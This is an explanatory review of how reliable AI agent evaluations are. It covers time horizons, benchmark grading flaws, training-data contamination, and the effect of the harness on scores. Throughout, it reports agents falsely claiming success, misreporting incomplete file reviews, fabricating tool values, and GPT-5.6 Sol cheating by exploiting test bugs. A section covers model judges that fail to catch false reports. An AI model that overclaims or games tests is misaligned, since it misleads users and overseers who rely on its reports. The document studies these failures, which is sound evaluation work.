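METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses task length in the working time of a skilled person. It estimates how long each task takes people, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length, and $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of less than 10 minutes. The value of $\beta$ here is invented, and METR doesn't claim that its curve holds so far from the middle. But the example shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can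 hand over two days of work and expect to get it back done.

The 16 hours refer to the human's time, not the agent's, which may be far shorter or far longer.

Khanal and colleagues add that a horizon doesn't distinguish between steady and erratic agents. A model with a two-hour horizon might solve half of all two-hour tasks on every attempt, or it might solve each of them on half its attempts.

Time horizons have grown quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4, from 2023, a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Khanal and colleagues cite METR's original finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In the January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The 80% horizon, a stricter measure, has also been rising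 fast. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated its doubling time at 4.2 months.

METR can no longer measure the best models well. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that a model fails about half the time, and it has too few long ones to confidently tell a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one. Some of its later estimates also depend on how it counts runs in which the model cheated.

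## How often do agents report work they have not done?

A failed run does less harm if the agent reports the failure. A customer told "I couldn't cancel the lamp" can phone the shop, but one told "I've cancelled the desk lamp" will wait for a refund that isn't coming. The second message is a false success, and an agent's success rate doesn't measure how often it sends one.

### A third of failures, a sixteenth of runs

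In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The benchmark's state check had marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. Advani searched the last message of each failure for set phrases, counting "successfully", "has been" and "all set" as claims of success, and "I cannot", "shall I proceed" and transfers to a human as admissions. A failed run with a claim and no admission was a false success, and one with both or neither was ambiguous.

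| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False successes per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4 |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6 |

The 616 false successes are 36% of the failures but only about 6% of all runs. A reader of a success message needs to know what share of such messages are false. That share was 7% (616 of 8,762) if all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, and higher if some did not.

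Models differed widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Telecom is the only domain where the simulated customer can also act and check whether the phone works. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 cases. The phrase list may also lower the telecom count, because many of its words are about refunds, bookings and orders. But even if every ambiguous telecom failure was a false success, the share would be only 21%, less than half that of the other two domains.

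More generally, the phrase search can label a run a false success even when the agent's message is true. Suppose a customer asks the shop to cancel a lamp and change an address, and the agent does only the first and writes "Your lamp has been cancelled." The run counts as a false success because it fails the state check and the message contains a claim phrase. A manual check of 200 labelled runs confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, so the search is probably fairly accurate. But the labels don't show whether the agent could have known that it had failed.

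Advani's second dataset, from AppWorld, needs no phrase search because the agent records its own status as `success` or `fail`. Agents recorded `success` in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. Another 1,042 runs with the same two agent designs stopped without recording a status, and counting those as failures lowers the share to 49%. Of the 2,014 runs that agents recorded as `success`, 1,425 (71%) had actually failed, compared with roughly 7% in τ²-bench. The AppWorld agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 and failed most of their tasks, so even a modest tendency to claim success would have produced mostly false claims.

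This is a workshop paper by a single author, and its AppWorld half is weak evidence about current models. But more recent work on coding agents has found larger numbers of false reports.

### Files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. Everything fitted in the models' contexts and nothing was broken. The researchers used the tool calls to work out which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had read at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

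By that lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A model judge then compared the agent's report with the list of missed files:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% | 35.9% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 13.3% |

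Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the first two rows "misleading". Across the twelve models, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also differed in how they misled. Grok 4.6, for example, claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 66%.

These claims matter because the files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while those that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished. Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

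The rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five review tasks, and they made them demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could bias the comparison against Anthropic's models.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). Unfaithful claims include false reports of success, but also any other claim about the work that the records contradict or don't support, such as a wrong count of files or an unproven explanation of a bug.

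In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though much of the work was real. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the requested pull request hadn't changed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post, also distinguishes claims the agent never checked, errors it left out of its summary, and work it never did.

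Users probably miss most of these claims. Tang and colleagues looked through 20,574 sessions for places where developers corrected the agent or objected, and found 1,221 cases of inaccurate reporting, or about six per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues drew the challenged claims from those cases. The 37% figure instead comes from annotators who compared each report with the records. The two figures use different units and definitions, but a gap this large is hard to explain by definitions alone.

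### What developers say

AI developers now look for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards (the documents that report a model's test results), and acknowledges in the card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from sub-agents without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues don't quote a rate from any of these cards. Readers would need to know the denominator of a developer's rate to compare it with the others, since Advani's 616 cases can be 36%, 7% or 6% depending on the denominator.

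OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks where the model earned a reward for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This result can't show whether the training had an effect, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be a different habit from admitting to skipping part of a tedious one.

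### Can a model judge catch it?

A team that can't check every result by hand might rely on a model judge. Advani tested five judges under five prompts on about 200 τ²-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and half real ones. One prompt showed the whole run, one removed the closing message, one removed everything the agent had written, one gave a checklist, and one told the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Advani used AUROC to measure how well the judges separated false successes from real ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

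| Judge | Whole run | Best of the five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 (closing message removed) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573 (whole run) |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 (closing message removed) |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545 (agent's writing removed) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 (checklist) |

Giving Sonnet 4.5 the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the expected actions, produced only 0.632.

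Advani blames the closing message. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs whose messages claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs whose messages admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Those runs may also have differed in other ways, so a small experiment tested the wording more directly. GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of runs that had honestly reported failure, making them sound confident, and two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Confident wording can therefore mislead a judge, much as it misled the crowd workers who rated imitation models, but it did so in only about a quarter of these runs.

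A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them tend to appear when an agent falsely reports success. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, it scored about 0.83.

This comparison favours the word counter in several ways. It learned from labelled examples, which the judges did not have. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored 0.65 to 0.71, not much better than the best judge. The way runs were labelled also helps it, because every false success contains a claim phrase by definition, whereas a successful run might not. Advani retrained the word counter without the closing messages and it still scored 0.92, but the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, so it could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

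The paper's practical claim is harder to defend. It says that if staff reviewed the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, the word counter would find 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. For any such test, the share of runs that are false successes equals the flag rate times precision (the share of flagged runs that are false successes) divided by recall (the share of false successes that it flags). With the paper's figures, this gives

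$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.72} \approx 7\% \quad \text{for the word counter}, \qquad \frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.13} \approx 45\% \quad \text{for the judge}.$$

The two methods were tested on sets of runs with very different proportions of false successes. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on this proportion, so they are the better evidence.

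Advani's test of judges on AppWorld, where none scored above 0.54, shows even less. Advani compared false successes with honest failures, but asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was "no" in both cases, so a judge that always gave that answer with the same confidence would score exactly 0.5.

Newer judges seem more capable. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the record of its work, and asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When it followed a procedure for checking each claim against the record, guided by a list of common errors, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This doesn't overturn Advani's result, because checking single claims in coding reports differs from judging whole customer-service runs. Yang and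 colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with their detector.

Finding the step where a run went wrong is harder than noticing that something went wrong. In *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which mostly uses synthetic runs with planted mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at recognising unsafe runs but 36 at finding the risky steps and naming the exact type of mistake.

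### When the tool returns nothing useful

Two studies from September 2026 look at the moment after a tool has failed to provide what the agent needs. In Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, a user asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that exists only behind a tool. The model has to call the tool, and every call returns something unusable. Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the tool's result, did this in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate depended heavily on what came back:

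| What the tool returned | Status in the response | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value, such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

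Adding an instruction to print `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before the answer cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, only reduced the rate to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the prompt needs to say that failure is an allowed outcome. But the first instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. This list closely matches the test's own cases, so it may account for much of the reduction.

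The instruction helped less when added to prompts from existing agent software. Adding it to the prompt from CrewAI, a popular framework, reduced dishonest answers from 28.3% to 6.1%.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, made the failure visible every time. Their 100 tasks cover unavailable pages, missing attachments, failed code, denied permissions and stale data. Six models answered each task twice under three sets of instructions, and human annotators labelled all 3,600 answers:

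| Instructions | False success | Invented detail | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false success under the basic instructions, at 34%, and that rate fell to zero with the four fields. Small, old models were not the main source of the problem.

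Neither study included working tools, so a model that always declared failure would have made no false claims in either. The results therefore can't show whether the new instructions make a model reject good data, a limitation Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. An operator should test for this before adopting either remedy.

### Invention, or a failure nobody announced?

Pressure from the user explains most of the difference between the two studies, one of which found no dishonest answers after explicit errors while the other found many false successes. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, the rate of false success was close to zero when the request was neutral, when the user was in a hurry, and when the user expected a particular answer. It reached 85% when the user forced a choice between answers. Each kind of request made up a fifth of the tasks, so requests to conceal the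 failure must account for nearly all the remaining false successes, at a rate of up to about 57%. The tasks also differed between these groups, so the wording of the request may not be the only cause.

In the neutral cases, models that received a clear error message nearly always reported it. The false answers in Sethi and colleagues' study came when the tool returned `ok` and the model had to work out that the value was missing. Their figures also combine invented values with relayed ones. "Your balance is $4,182.30" and "Your balance is [REDACTED]" both count as fabrication, although only the first would mislead anyone. The rates were highest where the tool had put something in the field for the model to repeat, which suggests that much of the problem is careless copying.

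An unannounced failure is therefore the better explanation for the ordinary cases. Software outside the model could fix this by checking each tool's response and turning a missing value into an explicit error before the model reads it. Sethi and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it.

It doesn't explain everything. When users pressed for an answer, models stated things they had no evidence for, with the failure in plain view.

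The file reviews are harder to classify. An agent gets no error message when it skips a file, so to notice the omission it would have to compare the list of files with its own tool calls. An experiment could settle this by having the harness give the agent a list of unopened files just before it writes its report. If the false claims of completeness then disappeared, the agents had lost track of their work, but if the claims continued, the agents were contradicting the list they had just been given.

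### Finishing without noticing

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) measures both mistakes in simulated houses, where an agent might have to turn on a lamp or move an object. The agent gets one camera image per step and no message about whether an action worked, and it must end by reporting the result. The paper scores the state of the house ($W$, the share of episodes where the goal holds at the end) separately from full success ($B$, the share where the agent also reports it correctly).

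Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes, but their full success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never filed a report and mostly kept walking around until it ran out of steps. A test that scored only full success would make InternVL look much worse at household tasks than it was.

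Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 filed a false report in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. The difference between $W$ and $B$ doesn't include these false reports, because it counts only goals that the agent reached and didn't report. For Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was 4 points, since the model seldom reached the goal. Across ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the agents misjudged the scene or used the report to end the episode.

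In another test, the agents were told when an object was out of reach or the way was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already reported fairly accurately, raised its full success rate by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its full success rate rose by only 0.9 points, and it ran out of steps without reporting more often than before. Unlike these agents, agents that work with text can often look up the result of an action. After cancelling the lamp, for example, a shop agent can read the order again before it writes to the customer.

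## When does a passed test fail to show the skill?

The rates of false success in the last section depend on graders correctly identifying failed runs, but graders make mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, seven violate task validity and seven violate outcome validity.

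Grading errors don't affect all agents equally. Suppose an agent completes a share $p$ of its tasks, and the grader passes a share $a$ of the completed tasks and a share $b$ of the others. The score is

$$S = pa + (1-p)b.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, an agent that completes 10% of the tasks scores 18%, and one that completes 95% scores 86%. The grader therefore overstates the weak agent's completion rate and understates the strong agent's. At $p = 0.5$ the errors cancel and the score is correct, although a tenth of the passes are for tasks the agent did not complete.

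### Credit for doing nothing

In τ-bench's airline tests, 38% of the tasks are impossible by design. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The grader passes the run if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In the retail tests, 6% of the tasks are impossible.

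The 38% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues attribute to this flaw applies only to the empty agent. An agent that reads the fare rules and explains why it can't change the ticket deserves to pass. But an agent that crashed would also pass, so a score of 35% on these tests is no evidence of skill.

Other graders accept wrong work because they check too little. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips. Its grader varied the numbers fed into each program but not their arrangement in memory, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the measured share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, agents could alter the files used to grade them, so an agent could have scored 100% without solving any of the tasks. This doesn't show that any agent on the leaderboard did so.

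### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix faults in the original SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

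They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description asked for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

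OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number 82, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated before the audit. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The audit sampled problems that a model had failed, so it was also better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Lenient tests let incorrect fixes pass, so problems with such tests would usually have stayed out of the sample. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that looked for lenient tests and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

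### Answers in the training data

The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a parameter of that name around that version.

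An unfair test lowers the scores of models that have only the description to work from, but a model that has seen the solution can still pass it. A high score on problems with unfair tests therefore partly measures what was in the training data.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had the correct solutions and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for this. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. Testing the same models on new problems of similar difficulty would help measure the effect.

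### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose longer tasks also come from the history of software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

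An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and two groups reviewed them:

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers, five per task | 249 | 34.1% |

The other 445 tasks got no such review, so any faults the filter missed aren't in these counts.

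A model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, even though 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those have tests that are too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. Even if the model passed every sound task and every lenient one, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, such as a missing requirement or an overly strict test. By the agents' count, that minimum is 26.

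Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, and some of the tasks may be less broken than the reviewers thought. Other passes may come from cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

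### One model, three time horizons

Better tests don't fully solve the problem of how to score an agent that got the result by breaking the rules, such as by copying a solution. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

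The estimate depends on how runs with cheating are treated. The second column below uses an invented task with ten attempts: two honest successes, three honest failures and five runs with cheating.

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 40% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
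| Successes | 70% | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a customer who wants to know how often the model does the work as asked, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on its honest runs, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

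The choice also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

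### The right refund by the wrong procedure

An agent can also pass a state check without any exploit and still do the job badly, by breaking the policy or giving the customer false information.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged from each transcript whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it was doing, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The paper calls a run that passed the test but failed any of these six conditions a "corrupt success" and does not count it as a success.

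| Model and domain | Success by the benchmark | Success with all six conditions | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but lower on the stricter one. When all four runs must be clean, GPT-5's retail score falls from 58% to 24%, and Mistral and Kimi score 4% or less.

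Unlike Advani's false successes, these runs passed the state check. Identifying them also depends more on judgement, and GPT-5 judged all three models, including itself. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but this check can't show how many violations the judge missed.

The word "corrupt" makes most of the violations sound worse than they were. Actions that broke the policy account for 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline tasks, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the others concern what the agent told the customer. A wrong delivery date counts as much as an unauthorised refund, and Cao and colleagues accept that weighting violations by severity would be better. Still, giving customers false information about prices or refund times is bad service, so even the milder violations are relevant to whether the agent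 can do this job.

Checking trajectories against fixed rules gives some supporting evidence without having a model judge each run. Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on their 285 procedural tasks, and none reached very high compliance.

Cao and colleagues also found faults in τ-bench itself. Sometimes the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that told the agent to go ahead, so the agent never got to act and the run passed by accident.

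### Would the maintainers accept it?

Most software projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept, and their decisions provide a further check. METR (2026) compared maintainers' decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. LeadDev puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

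Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. It then divided the acceptance rate for an agent's changes by the rate for these human-written ones. In a hypothetical case where maintainers accept 80% of the human-written changes and 40% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted rate is 40/80, or 50%. The finding that about half of the agents' changes would be rejected still holds after this correction.

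A rejected fix may still work. A summary on daily.dev lists three reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do the main job. The last two are failures of agentic skill. Poor code quality is more debatable, because the benchmark required only a fix that passes the tests, and an agent given the project's style rules might have followed them.

METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. Human contributors normally get comments and revise their changes, but the agents couldn't. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be different for current ones.

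### Failures that belong to the setup

Scores can also be too low because something in the agent's environment broke. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs on three of the benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles are too common to ignore, but they didn't necessarily cause all of those failures, since agents can also meet them in tasks they complete.

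Some agents failed because they received conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, required agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, but the harness required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Agents that followed the harness sometimes returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked as a wrong answer.

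A model can also do worse because of its settings or its supplier. In 21 of 36 comparisons, letting a model reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lower, so the highest reasoning setting may not give a model's best performance. Some suppliers changed the model behind a name without notice, so two tests under the same name may have used different models.

When a test uses live websites, changes to those sites can lower an agent's score even though the agent hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They report that this lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. Those 13 tasks make up 28% of the section, so an agent would lose the full 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all of them.

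The same search of run records also revealed scores that were too high. In eight cases, an agent on AssistantBench had found the correct answers online. A ready-made agent in τ-bench's official software had examples from the test in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

### What better tests cost

The easiest remedy is to check that an agent that does nothing fails the test and that a program that performs the correct solution passes it. This would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, though it wouldn't catch a test that rejects an unusual correct solution.

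Correcting the tasks takes much more labour. OpenAI's two audits needed at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers. Correction does help. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that removing τ-bench tasks with known grading errors improved nearly every agent's predictability score. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But SWE-bench Verified, itself a corrected set, still had at least 82 faulty problems after about 5,100 expert reviews in 2024. Correcting a public test also can't remove its answers from a model's training data.

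Reading trajectories can catch copied answers, broken tools and skipped procedures. The 21,730 runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average, but some tests are far more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected it to cost $20,000. The leaderboard's data have since grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but only nine models appear on every benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the runs that their search had flagged, which gives little evidence about what the search missed. Outsiders can't read the trajectories unless developers publish them, as the Princeton researchers recommend.

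Private tasks reduce the risk that models have seen the answers. OpenAI now favours tests like its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. The larger drawback is that outsiders can't inspect a private test, as they can the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. They have to trust the test's owner, who may also be selling the model being tested.

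Human review comes closest to the judgement that matters in use, but reviewers disagree and their time is expensive. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers and the agents overlapped on what was wrong in only 74% of cases. Reviewing every run is rarely feasible. At five minutes each, the 10,140 runs that each model made on Thinkingbox would take one person 845 hours. Reviewing a random sample is more realistic. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen passes and reject 10% of them, the true share of bad passes is probably between 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to correct a misleading score, but not to rank two models that are a point apart.

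## How much of the skill lies outside the model?

Even a perfect grader would score a model together with its harness. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how efficiently a model plays with how efficiently people do, so it isn't just the share of games solved.

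ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses context-management features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

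| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores are each harness's best result, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses use the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80. A bigger budget doesn't explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7% run ($26,098).

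OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests a reason, based on a July experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. Sol's context still held its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

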